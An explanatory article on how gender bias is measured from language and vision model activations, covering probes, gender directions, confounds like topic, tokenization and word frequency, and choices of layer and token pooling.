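# Measuring gender bias in neural network activations

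## What a gender bias score from activations measures

A neural network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input such as a sentence or a photograph into an output. Most research on gender bias looks at outputs, such as which pronoun a language model writes after "the nurse" or which of two equally qualified applicants it recommends. Other research computes scores from the activations. Such a score may be a distance between two groups of inputs, the accuracy of a small classifier, or a position on a line from "male" to "female". All of these are called gender bias, but they measure different things, and a network can score high on some of them without treating anyone unfairly.

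### From a sentence to a vector

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "My friend is a nurse" makes five tokens if every word stays whole. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention heads in each layer bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result for each token separately. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer, and each place in the list is a unit. A hidden state is therefore a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units, which is why researchers speak of distances and directions between hidden states. These activations change with every input, unlike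 the network's parameters, which stay the same once training ends.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 units in each hidden state, so five tokens produce about 655,000 activations. Reducing these to a single score for the sentence requires discarding or averaging nearly all of them. One common shortcut is to keep only the hidden state of the last token at one layer. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, justify this on the grounds that each token's hidden state takes in information from all the tokens before it, so the last one can serve as a summary of the whole prompt. That holds for models that generate text from left to right. In BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, attention heads draw on both sides of a token, as van der Wal (2026) explains in *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral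 thesis on measuring bias in language models. Models that accept images split each image into patches and process these in the same layers as words.

The earliest studies used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes each word as a point in a 300-dimensional space where words of similar meaning lie close together. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction in such a space and showed that the vectors completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test of implicit associations to word vectors and concluded that ordinary text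 holds "accurate imprints of our historic biases". Later contextual models such as BERT give "nurse" a different vector in every sentence. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) recounts how May and colleagues had extended Caliskan's test to whole sentences by 2019. More recently, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, studied BERT and its relatives layer by layer, and Bouchouchi and colleagues did the same for large language models that follow instructions.

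### Three questions about one nurse

The sentences "My friend is a nurse and she works nights" and "My friend is a nurse and he works nights" are a minimal pair because they differ only in the pronoun.

To test whether gender can be read from the activations, a researcher collects the hidden states at "nights" for many such pairs and trains a probe, a small classifier, to tell the "she" versions from the "he" versions. If the probe does well on pairs it has not seen, the hidden states carry information about gender, and they usually do. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026), a probe trained on images of people whose gender was plain to see reached 97% accuracy at the network's fourth layer. The information can also be in several places at once. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) found five separate units in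 a BERT-based model that each predicted gender fairly well alone. A high score is unsurprising, since the sentence did contain "she", and a model that lost track of the pronoun could not go on to write about "her shift". The score does not measure what the network associates with nursing.

The hidden states for the two versions will differ because the inputs differ, so the distance between them is little evidence of bias. A more useful test is to pick a quantity that should be the same for both versions and check whether it changes. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, picked expertise. They averaged the hidden states of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences typical of a beginner, which gave them a direction from novice to expert. They then put work-related questions to three models,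 added "For reference, I'm a woman" or "I'm a man", and measured how far along that direction the last hidden state lay. In the nurse example, the same test would check whether "she" moves the friend towards the novice end. The paper's evidence on gender is thin, because the abstract lists gender among the attributes that influence the score, but the caption to the main results reports no significant difference between the genders. The design is still a good example of how this kind of test depends on a prior judgement about what gender should leave unchanged.

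To test whether a network associates the word "nurse" itself with a gender, a researcher can measure the hidden state at that word. In a left-to-right model, this state is the same whether "he" or "she" appears later in the sentence, so any lean towards one gender must come from training and not from the sentence. Bouchouchi and colleagues ran this test on prompts such as "My friend is a nurse". They computed a gender direction from pairs like "woman" and "man", then measured where each prompt's last hidden state fell along it. In the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, "nurse" and "librarian" fell on the female side, and "electrician" and "programmer" fell on the male side. Control prompts about diseases showed little spread. BERT also uses the words after "nurse", so the same test there would need a sentence with no gendered pronoun.

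Most people would accept a network that keeps track of "she", but not one that rates the same nurse as less expert after "she" than after "he". People disagree about whether a network should associate the word "nurse" on its own with one gender. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, distinguish factual gender, which is part of the meaning of words like "woman", from stereotypical gender, which social expectation attaches to words like "nurse" and which varies with time and culture.

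A network may not process stereotyped gender separately from gender stated by a pronoun. Veloso and Schütze searched two models for circuits, small sets of components and connections that reproduce at least 80% of the full model's performance on a task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit they found for guessing gender from stereotyped words also reproduced all of the model's performance at naming gender from a pronoun. A score meant to measure only the gender that the network associates with "nurse" may therefore also measure how it processes "she".

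### Encoded association and expressed bias

A link between gender and something else that a researcher can read from activations is an encoded association. The lean of "nurse" towards female is one, and a link between "woman" and low expertise would be another; the bare presence of "she" in a hidden state is not. Expressed bias, by contrast, is a gender difference in what the model writes, chooses or predicts. Bouchouchi and colleagues measured it with the same prompts they used for the activations. Six neutral openings ("My friend", "Someone I know" and so on) with ten continuations each gave 60 texts about a nurse, and a second language model labelled every text female, male or neutral. The score is

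(female − male) / (female + male + neutral),

which runs from −1 to 1. With 45 female, 5 male and 10 neutral texts it comes to about 0.67. A model that always avoids gender gets zero, and so does a model that writes "she" half the time and "he" the other half.

The main reason to examine activations as well as the outputs people see is that developers train models to sound neutral, which makes neutral text weak evidence that a model has no gender associations. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed four image-reading models 60 generated pictures of nurses whose gender was impossible to tell. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models used gender-neutral language every time, and the fourth did so for 92% of the pictures. When asked to guess male or female in one word, the models chose female for between 42% and 67% of the same pictures. Their neutrality therefore depended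 on what they were asked. A patient tester could have found this from outputs alone, without examining activations. But nobody can try every prompt, and activations offer some hope of detecting an association before anyone finds the prompt that brings it out.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues add a reason unrelated to prompts. Image search, content ranking and hiring tools increasingly take a network's internal vectors as input, so an association in those vectors can affect people even when the network generates no text. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar raise the same concern about systems that use such vectors to retrieve documents.

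Expressed bias does not simply reflect encoded associations, though. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report cases in which the activations for babysitters leaned female but the models answered "male". When Bouchouchi and colleagues trained models further to reduce gender bias, expressed bias on the simple prompts fell substantially, while the encoded associations weakened but remained.

### Bias as a latent property

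Neither of these is yet bias in the everyday sense, which involves unfair treatment of somebody. Van der Wal's thesis connects them to it by defining model bias as a latent property of a model that either shows when the model treats people unfairly or discriminates against them, or allows a researcher to predict such treatment. "Latent" means that nobody can observe the property directly, so researchers have to infer it from patterns across many outputs or from internal representations.

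Van der Wal proposes treating bias scores like IQ tests, as imperfect stand-ins for something that can't be observed directly. A score twice as high doesn't necessarily mean twice the bias, and a measure may separate extreme bias from high bias but not high from medium. Most scores also reduce gender to male and female, so conclusions drawn from them apply only to those two categories. A low score doesn't prove that bias is absent, because a probe can miss gender information that is spread over many units and still affects the output. A probe can also detect gender information that has no effect on the model's behavior.

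It is also not entirely clear what counts as one test-taker. A model before and after extra training could count as two, and so could one model under two different sets of standing instructions. Van der Wal lets the researcher choose but wants the choice stated.

The part of the definition about prediction matters most for activation scores. A score unrelated to how a model treats people may still describe something real in the network, but it does not measure bias under this definition.

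### Is encoding gender already bias?

Researchers disagree about whether encoding gender has to be linked to treatment to count as bias. On one view, encoding gender is ordinary knowledge and bias begins with its use. Bouchouchi and colleagues write that knowledge of social reality is "not inherently problematic", though it may lead to systematic differences in treatment. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) lists tasks that a network would fail if it didn't encode gender, such as keeping to the pronouns a user has given, naming Maria Skłodowska-Curie as the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and choosing between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" when translating "the doctor" into German. Limisiewicz and colleagues still want to avoid stereotypes, so they want a model to continue "The king laughed because" with "he" but to favour no pronoun after "The salesperson laughed because".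 Bryson (2016), a co-author of the word-vector study, doubts that knowledge and bias can be separated so easily. She argues that if the meaning of a word is no more than how people use it, then its associations are part of its meaning, and a system that learns from text will also absorb the prejudiced ones.

Others count the association itself as the problem. Sun and colleagues distinguish allocation bias, where a system distributes resources unfairly, from representation bias, where it detracts from a group's standing. They class gendered associations in embeddings and parameters as representation bias, with no further condition. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar go further and call a network biased at a given layer if gender is significantly easier to extract there than from the same network with random parameters. They argue that such information is a risk because a system that ranks résumés could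 use any gender information it holds. The position in Van der Wal's thesis is somewhere between these views, with the associations located in the model and the harm depending on who uses it and for what. But Van der Wal rejects the common reply that models only mirror the world. Training text overrepresents some voices, on this view, and a widely used model helps shape the world.

The definition Zakizadeh and Pilehvar use seems too broad. Under it, a network would count as biased if it merely kept track of "she" in a biography or could do the tasks that Limisiewicz and colleagues describe. Extractable gender is better understood as a precondition for some kinds of unfairness. Sun and colleagues' position is harder to dismiss because it concerns associations like the one between "nurse" and "female".

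That association also exists in the labour market. In the US figures that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite, 87% of nurses are women, and Caliskan and colleagues had already found that occupations with more women have word vectors closer to female words. Someone who sees encoding as knowledge can therefore say that the network has learned something true. But "my friend" is one person, and about one in eight nurses is a man. A model can also exaggerate a majority. Before the extra training, the continuations that Bouchouchi and colleagues collected for "nurse" were almost exclusively female. An activation score alone cannot show whether the network has learned the proportion or exaggerated it, because no point on a gender direction corresponds to 87%.

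## Choosing inputs and removing confounds

The text or images a researcher gives the network determine which question an activation score can answer. They also determine what differs between the groups besides gender, because sentences about women and sentences about men rarely differ in gender alone. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) borrows the rule from psychology that a test predicts best when it is about as general or as specific as the thing it should predict. The paper applies this rule to tests of outputs, but it seems just as sensible for activations. For example, someone worried about a tool that ranks résumés will probably learn more from using résumés as inputs than from using single words.

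### Five kinds of input

| Input | What it can test | What tends to vary along with gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal pairs | Whether gender is readable; whether it changes something it should leave alone | How common the marker is |
| First names | The same, for gender that the text only implies | Race, age, popularity, number of tokens |
| Neutral prompts about occupations | Whether the network associates an occupation with a gender | Pay, workplace and word frequency of the occupations |
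| Natural text | Whether gender is readable in realistic writing | Topic, writing style, length |
| Photographs | All three, depending on the picture | Objects, background, colour, clothing |

Minimal pairs, which differ only in a gender marker such as "he" or "she", are the cleanest input because any difference in the activations must come from the marker. However, probes separate these pairs almost perfectly, which leaves little room for comparing networks. The markers also differ in how often they occur, so a difference in activations may not reflect gender alone. In the English Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, according to *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023).

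First names suit tests of fair treatment because real applications and emails carry names, but they are a poor stand-in for gender itself. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) criticises language researchers for assuming that some names have an obvious gender, or one that holds across languages. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, computed a gender direction in four language models and measured where 470 first names fell along it. The positions correlated with the share of female bearers in US records, but a classifier given only a name's position predicted its more common gender correctly for just 68% to 81% of names, depending on the model. The same name's position also shifted with the occupation in the sentence, towards female near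 "nurse" and towards male near "comedian".

Neutral prompts such as "My friend is a nurse" compare occupations that differ in many ways besides gender. For example, nurses and electricians work in different places and appear in different kinds of text. The wording around the occupation can also change the score.

Natural text, such as biographies or emails, is closest to a deployed model's input but has the most confounds. Photographs can be used for any of the three questions. The first two need people whose gender is visible, and the third, about association, needs people whose gender is hidden, like the generated nurses described earlier. But photographic minimal pairs hardly exist, because replacing a woman with a man also changes hair, clothes and build. Researchers can generate matched pictures, but these bring in the image generator's own stereotypes, as *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*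 (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Which groups to compare

Comparing a female group with a male group shows the gap between them, but not which group differs from neutral. Suppose a sentence scores 3 on a scale from novice to expert with "she" and 5 with "he". If the same sentence scores 5 without a pronoun, the female marker lowers perceived expertise, but if it scores 3, the male marker raises it. A neutral baseline is therefore worth the extra work, though it is rarely neutral in every respect. Dropping the pronoun shortens the sentence, and "they" can mean several people. A baseline sentence about a nurse may already lean female because of the association under study.

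A score that places terms on a line from male to female handles non-binary terms poorly. A term for a non-binary person might fall near the middle of the line, but so might "table", and the two would then have similar scores. Treating non-binary terms as a third group avoids this problem, but pronouns such as "xe" are rare in training text, so rarity could explain much of any difference between this group and the other two.

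An and Rudinger (2023) acknowledge in *Nichelle and Nancy* that US birth records list sex assigned at birth, so researchers can't use them to study chosen names or fairness towards transgender and non-binary people. An and Baumler's team went beyond two groups by sorting names into ten bands by their share of female bearers. The middle bands held few names, since each name also had to be fairly common and strongly associated with one racial group. These bands also don't represent non-binary people, because a name that many men and many women share is only ambiguous about gender.

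### How a confound produces a gap

Suppose one unit fires at 8 in sentences about hospitals and at 2 in all others, and ignores gender completely. A researcher collects sentences about women, 60% of which concern hospitals, and sentences about men, 20% of which do. The group means are

female: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6

male: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2

The gap between the two groups' averages is 2.4, which is the difference in their shares of hospital sentences (0.4) times the difference in average firing between topics (6). Both groups average 8 on hospital sentences and 2 on the others, so the gap disappears when the researcher compares sentences on the same topic. It would also disappear if hospital sentences made up 40% of each group, because both groups would then average 4.4.

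Collecting more sentences does not help, because a larger sample only estimates the 2.4 more precisely. Using a probe does not help either. With equal numbers of female and male sentences, a probe given only this unit could predict "female" whenever the activation is 8 and "male" otherwise, and it would be right 70% of the time. The unit carries information about gender in this collection only because topic does. In another collection, with topics balanced across genders, the same probe would do no better than chance.

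### When the topic is part of the bias

Whether to remove the 2.4 depends on where the topics came from. In the example, they came from the researcher's collection, so topic is a confound and the 2.4 should be removed. Suppose instead that a model is given the instructions "Write a sentence about Emma at work" and "Write a sentence about James at work", and the researcher records the unit's activation while the model writes. The model places Emma in a hospital 60% of the time and James 20% of the time. The numbers are the same as before, but here the name changed the topic, which changed the activation.

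Statisticians call such an intermediate step a mediator. Comparing Emma's hospital sentences only with James's hospital sentences would give a gap of zero and hide the stereotype that produced the whole difference. A researcher who wants to know whether gender affects the unit by any route needs the total effect of the name, which is 2.4. The effect with topic held fixed, which is zero, shows only whether the unit responds to gender directly.

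If changing the gender in the input could change a variable, controlling for that variable removes part of the effect of gender.

Cases are harder when a system reads text by or about real people. Suppose more women than men write about hospitals. The network did not cause that difference, but if its hospital unit lowers a recommended salary, women will on average receive lower recommendations, even though the unit does not respond to gender. Statistics cannot settle whether that is unfair, so it is sensible to report the gap both with and without controlling for topic, and to explain why topic differs between the groups.

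An and Rudinger argue that even if unequal treatment came mainly from how a model splits names into tokens, that finding would not resolve the fairness concern, though it might suggest a technical fix. Valentini and colleagues similarly call the rarity of female words "a type of bias in itself", but they want researchers to measure it by counting words, separately from stereotyped contexts.

### Rare names and split names

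Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, tend to keep common names whole and split rare ones. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, found that this affects men's and women's names unequally. They counted 3,757 US first names in the training text of four older models, or in reconstructions of it. In Wikipedia, the median name given mainly to white men occurred 28,455 times, and the median name given mainly to white women 5,968 times. BERT's tokenizer kept 62% of these men's names whole and 31% of these women's names.

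To test whether a name's rarity affects its hidden states, Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit comments containing "Taylor" and substituted each of the other names in turn, so that all names appeared in identical contexts. The hidden states of rare names varied less from one comment to the next. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its hidden states across comments ranged from −0.52 to −0.76. If women's names are rarer, a researcher who compares how widely the hidden states of female and male names spread may be measuring rarity rather than gender. The paper's explanation, that the models had overfitted rare names to a few remembered contexts, has weaker support because it rested partly on a comparison between layers that Wolfe (2022) withdrew in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* after finding a bug in the code.

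An and Rudinger then tried to separate gender from token count. They sorted 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens and put them into multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each name, they recorded how often a BERT model chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent". These error patterns differed between most male and female groups with the same number of tokens, and between names of the same gender with few and many tokens. Both factors therefore mattered, although the pattern was weaker in two other models. *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models* (2023) also reports a direct effect of name frequency on predictions.

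The imbalance persists in current tokenizers. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined twelve of them. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 49.8% of the male names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of the female names. After adjustment for frequency and length, male names still had 3.36 times the odds of being a single token.

Nayeem and Rafiei also measured what the difference does to hidden states. They built 200 pairs of names with the same associated gender and race, similar frequency and similar length, where one name was a single token and the other took two or three. "Emily" and "Emilee" illustrate the contrast. They put the names into short descriptions, for example of job candidates, and at a middle layer read off the probability P(a) that the model would assign to each of a set of adjectives a. Each adjective had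 a weight w(a) between −5 and 5 for how strongly it expressed the quality in question. The score was

S = Σ P(a) × w(a)

On held-out pairs, single-token names scored 0.072 higher on competence for hiring and 0.131 higher on promise for a fellowship, averaged over three models. The differences were large in Qwen3-4B, tiny in Llama-3.1-8B and mixed in Ministral-3-3B.

The hospital arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much tokenization could skew a gender comparison. If male names were single tokens 24 percentage points more often than female names, and single-token names scored 0.072 higher, tokenization alone would raise the average male score by about 0.017 relative to the female average. That is small, but so are many of the gaps researchers report. This is only an illustration, since the share of single-token names differs between tokenizers.

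Evidence from model outputs gives less reason to worry about token count. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 answers in which small models chose which of two names better fitted a sentence. They estimated the effects of gender, age, popularity and race together. Gender had the largest effect of the four, with a preference for female names, but the order of the two options mattered more than any of them. A plot of token counts showed little relation to the choices, so they left token count out of the statistical model, which makes this a weak test. Token count could well also change a middle layer's activations without changing the final choice.

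### Word frequency in embedding scores

Valentini and colleagues showed that a common score can show gender bias where none can exist. The score takes a word's average similarity to female words such as "she" and "daughter" and subtracts its average similarity to male words. In static word embeddings, it tended to place very frequent words on the male side. To test whether this reflected real associations in the text, they shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, five times, and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys every association between words, yet the score still placed frequent words on the male side.

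The shuffled-text experiment is clear evidence that word frequency confounds the bias score. A score based directly on how often words occur near each other did not follow frequency in the same way, so the problem came from the embeddings. The experiment is hard to repeat on large language models, because training one on shuffled text just to check a bias score is impractical. The result is still a reason to compare occupations whose names appear about equally often.

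### Grammatical gender

In Spanish and German, every noun has a grammatical gender, including nouns for things. The word for "sun" is masculine in Spanish and feminine in German, and the word for "moon" is the reverse, so these genders can hardly reflect what people think of the sun or moon. Articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so the Spanish word "luna" (moon) appears with some of the same articles and adjective forms as words for women.

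McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained word embeddings on film subtitles and tested whether masculine nouns were closer to male words and feminine nouns to female words. The effect size was 1.9 in both German and Spanish. For the stereotype linking men with careers and women with family, the effect sizes were only 0.85 and 1.0 respectively, and neither was statistically significant. When they reduced every word in the training text to its dictionary form, which removes gender agreement, the grammatical effect nearly disappeared.

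Their data also contain a real version of the hospital comparison. The link between gender and career disappeared among masculine nouns in both languages but remained among feminine nouns, clearly so in German. A single "controlled" figure would have hidden that difference.

One remedy is to estimate grammatical gender separately and subtract it. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) did this for static embeddings, using one direction for grammatical gender and another for the gender of people, and still found bias in Spanish and French. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) extended the method to hidden states. Xiao and Li took about 6,000 inanimate nouns in each language, averaged the masculine and feminine nouns separately, and used the difference between the two averages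 as the grammatical direction. Removing this direction should erase the gap between "sol" and "luna" but keep the one between "actor" and "actriz".

Xiao and Li compared directions derived from plain templates with directions derived from Wikipedia sentences, in six combinations of language and model. The template directions were better at erasing the gap between nouns in all six. On the combined score, which also rewards keeping the distinction between occupation words, each source scored higher in three combinations, so Xiao and Li's preference for templates looks somewhat overstated.

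### Writing style

Natural text by women and men can differ in style as well as topic. Earlier linguistic research found that women more often use hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we" instead of "I". In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles, one with these features and one without. They added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. They then trained probes on the averaged activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 1,034 prompts in both styles.

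The probe for style, which the paper calls the linguistic feature, reached an accuracy of 0.988. The probe for the gender of the sign-off name reached 0.717, where guessing would give about 0.5. Both peaked at layer 5. A "gender probe" trained on text by real women and men may therefore have learned style instead. However, the two accuracies are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 changed wording throughout the prompt, while the name occupied only a few tokens and averaging over the whole prompt dilutes its signal.

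Van Koevering and Field also suggest that models may treat style as a proxy for gender, because both can be read from the same layer. That does not follow, since one layer can hold many unrelated distinctions. They also describe style and gender as lying in largely separate directions within that layer.

Style may still matter for fairness. In emails and job applications, the models mostly answered prompts written in the style associated with women in plainer and less formal language, while the sign-off names made practically no difference. Simple imitation of the prompt did not fully explain this. If women write this way more often, they get different answers because of their style, and a study that held style fixed would miss this. Style is a confound, however, when the claim is that the network responds to gender itself.

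### Objects and backgrounds

The surroundings in a photograph often reveal a person's gender. Hirota and colleagues trained classifiers on four standard collections of images with some of the information removed. A classifier given only a list of the objects in the picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. When the person was blacked out, accuracy was 58% to 66%. Lighting was almost no help in three of the four collections.

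They then altered the pictures and remeasured gender bias in models that answer questions about images. They scored bias as the difference in how often a model answered "yes" to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" for pictures of men and pictures of women. Masking 10% of the objects shifted the score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, by 20% on average. Lightly blurring the background shifted that model's score by 166% on one collection. Changes in lighting usually moved scores by less than 10%. Masking objects moved one model from least biased to second most biased in the ranking.

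Some of these percentages are large because the original gaps were small. A gap that grows from 1 to 2.7 percentage points, for example, has risen by 170%. The change in the models' ranking is more worrying, because people use such rankings to choose between models.

These results all concern model outputs, so they do not show how much an activation score would change. But a background can affect the output only by changing activations inside the model, and a score that averages over every image patch includes the background directly.

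### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to swap gender markers. To compute their gender direction, An and Baumler's team took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each gendered word and made a copy of each with the gendered words exchanged. Every topic then occurred equally often with both genders, which would reduce the hospital gap to zero. However, some swapped sentences make little sense ("he gave birth in March"), which may itself affect the activations. Swapping also tests only explicit markers. In Van Koevering and Field's experiment, a study that swapped names alone would have found almost nothing. Rewriting the whole text also changes its style, but the result is less natural. Human raters scored the rewritten prompts 3.84 out of 5 for realism, against 4.37 for real ones.

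Matching means choosing female and male examples that agree on other properties, such as the frequency and token count of names. It works only for recorded properties. Nayeem and Rafiei matched on several properties but still do not claim that tokenization causes the differences they found, because nobody outside the developers knows how often each name appeared in a model's training data. Matching can also produce an unrepresentative sample. If most female names take several tokens and most male names take one, every pair matched on token count includes a name that is unusual for its gender.

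Stratifying keeps all the examples but compares women and men within each topic, then averages the gaps. Each topic needs enough sentences about women and about men, and in the hospital example only 20 of every 100 sentences about men concern hospitals. Broad topics can also hide other differences between the sentences about women and men. If the women in the hospital sentences are mostly nurses and the men mostly surgeons, a unit that responds to surgery will still show a gap within that topic.

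Control concepts show what the method returns when gender is not involved. The researcher repeats the calculation on a distinction unrelated to gender and compares the size of the result. An and Baumler's team used random word pairs, which produced no single dominant direction like the one they found for gender. The earlier study of "nurse" and "electrician" used disease prompts as a control, and Hirota and colleagues used lighting.

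A control is informative only if it shares the suspected confound. Comparing common and rare male names can reveal a frequency effect, which random word pairs of equal frequency would miss. The control also has to be unrelated to gender in the data being used. In Hirota and colleagues' fourth collection, for example, lighting alone predicted gender 60% of the time.

Hirota and colleagues warn that removing every feature that correlates with gender can also remove cues that carry real information. Hair and clothing, for example, predict gender in a photograph, but viewers also rely heavily on them to recognise it. If a researcher masked all such cues, there would be no groups left to compare.

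## Extracting and averaging activations

After choosing the inputs, a researcher has to decide which activations to record and how to combine them. Recent studies of gender bias make these choices differently. Bouchouchi and colleagues kept only the last token of each prompt. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, averaged over all the tokens and scanned the layers. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) used the token in which the model gives its answer, at four layers. Each choice discards some information, so the same model and sentences can produce very different scores.

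### Layer

In the first layers, a token's hidden state mostly reflects the token itself. Information about "she" reaches a later word such as "nights" only after attention heads move it there. The last layers increasingly work to predict the next token. Researchers who want to measure an abstract quality therefore tend to choose a layer near the middle. Fuentes and Mueller, for example, measured expertise at layer 13 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B.

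There does not seem to be one layer where gender sits. The probe that Van Koevering and Field trained on sign-off names peaked early, at layer 5 of 28, but its accuracy at most other layers was still 0.61 to 0.68. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found gender much deeper, at layer 18 of OLMo-7B-Instruct. They had asked the model to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, and 94% of the patients it made up were women, against about 76% of real US patients. They then replaced the activations at one token and one layer with those from the word "Male" in "The patient is Male", a technique called activation patching. If p is the probability of the model writing "Male" before the replacement and p* the probability after it, the score for that token and layer is

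(p* − p) / (1 − p)

Averaged over six diseases, the score was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name.

The two results are compatible, because a probe finds where gender is readable, while patching finds where changing the activations alters the output. Patching at layer 18 also failed to change the patient's gender until Ahsan and colleagues multiplied the inserted activations by two or more, so the network was no longer running on activations of normal size. A researcher should choose the layer before looking at the scores, since picking the layer with the largest gap afterwards inflates the result.

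### Hidden state, attention head or neuron

In most current models, each layer adds its own contribution to the hidden state it receives. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes this as

h(new) = h(old) + F(Norm(h(old)))

where Norm rescales the hidden state and F stands for the layer's attention heads and feed-forward network. The hidden state is thus a running total of everything the layers have added so far. It is the safest choice for asking whether gender information is present at all, but it can't show which part of the network put the information there.

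A researcher can record single attention heads or single neurons inside the feed-forward networks. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) identifies "gender neurons" in the lower layers that respond to words such as "nurse" and "guard" and shift the probabilities of "woman" and "man". However, one part's contribution may be offset by another's, so a neuron that raises the probability of "herself" is weak evidence about the model if a second neuron lowers it by the same amount.

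Ahsan and colleagues located gender in the output of the feed-forward networks, but for a later test on predicting depression, they replaced the whole hidden state at the prompt's last token.

### Which token, or the average of all

The hidden state at the occupation word is suited to questions about the occupation itself, but in a left-to-right model it cannot reflect a pronoun that comes later. When a prompt states an identity, most of the effect can come from the activations at the identity word. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), patching the first feed-forward layer at that word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every token.

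The last token's activation can draw on the whole sentence, but it is also used to predict the next token. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that this activation is sensitive to punctuation and position, and finds that an average over all tokens better represents which language a text is in. An answer token contains the answer, so a probe there may detect only what the model has just written.

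Averaging over tokens makes the result depend on length. "My friend is a nurse and she works nights" has nine tokens if every word stays whole, and the six before the pronoun have the same hidden states in the "he" version. Suppose one unit's gap between the versions is 6 at the pronoun, 2 at "works" and 1 at "nights". The last-token gap is 1, and the gap between the averages is

(6 + 2 + 1) / 9 = 1

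The two match only by coincidence. Adding nine words to the start of the sentence would reduce the averaged gap to 0.5, even if the network's response to the pronoun did not change.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) analyzes the extreme case of two texts that differ only in their last token. The gap between their averaged activations is the gap at the last token divided by the number of tokens, and measurements on 5,030 items matched this almost perfectly. The median text had under 20 tokens in one dataset and about 195 in another, so averaging shrank the gaps roughly ten times as much in the second. The study was about whether models represent claims as true, but the same arithmetic applies to gender.

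How much the choice of pooling rule matters depends on the concept. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as politeness and academic tone, in three language models. It scored each rule by the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The last token scored 0.764, the average of all tokens 0.770 and the best rule 0.780. The first token scored 0.502, as expected, because it comes before the rest of the text.

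These averages understate how much the choice matters, because they include concepts that almost every rule detects and concepts that no rule detects. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The ranking also varied by model, with the last token doing better than the average in Llama-3.1-8B and worse in Mistral-7B.

Gender was not among the 17 concepts, and results for other concepts are mixed. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that averaging worked slightly better for sentiment, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) studied company texts and found that the last token was best for detecting environmental content. For social and governance content, taking each unit's highest value across the tokens worked best, which preserves signals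 confined to a few words. The same rule may suit gender markers, since a pronoun or a name also occupies only a few tokens.

Some studies use different token positions to compute a direction and to score prompts. Fuentes and Mueller computed their expertise direction from averages over all tokens but scored each prompt at its last token. Hidden states at the last token have their own typical values, so a direction computed there would probably differ somewhat.

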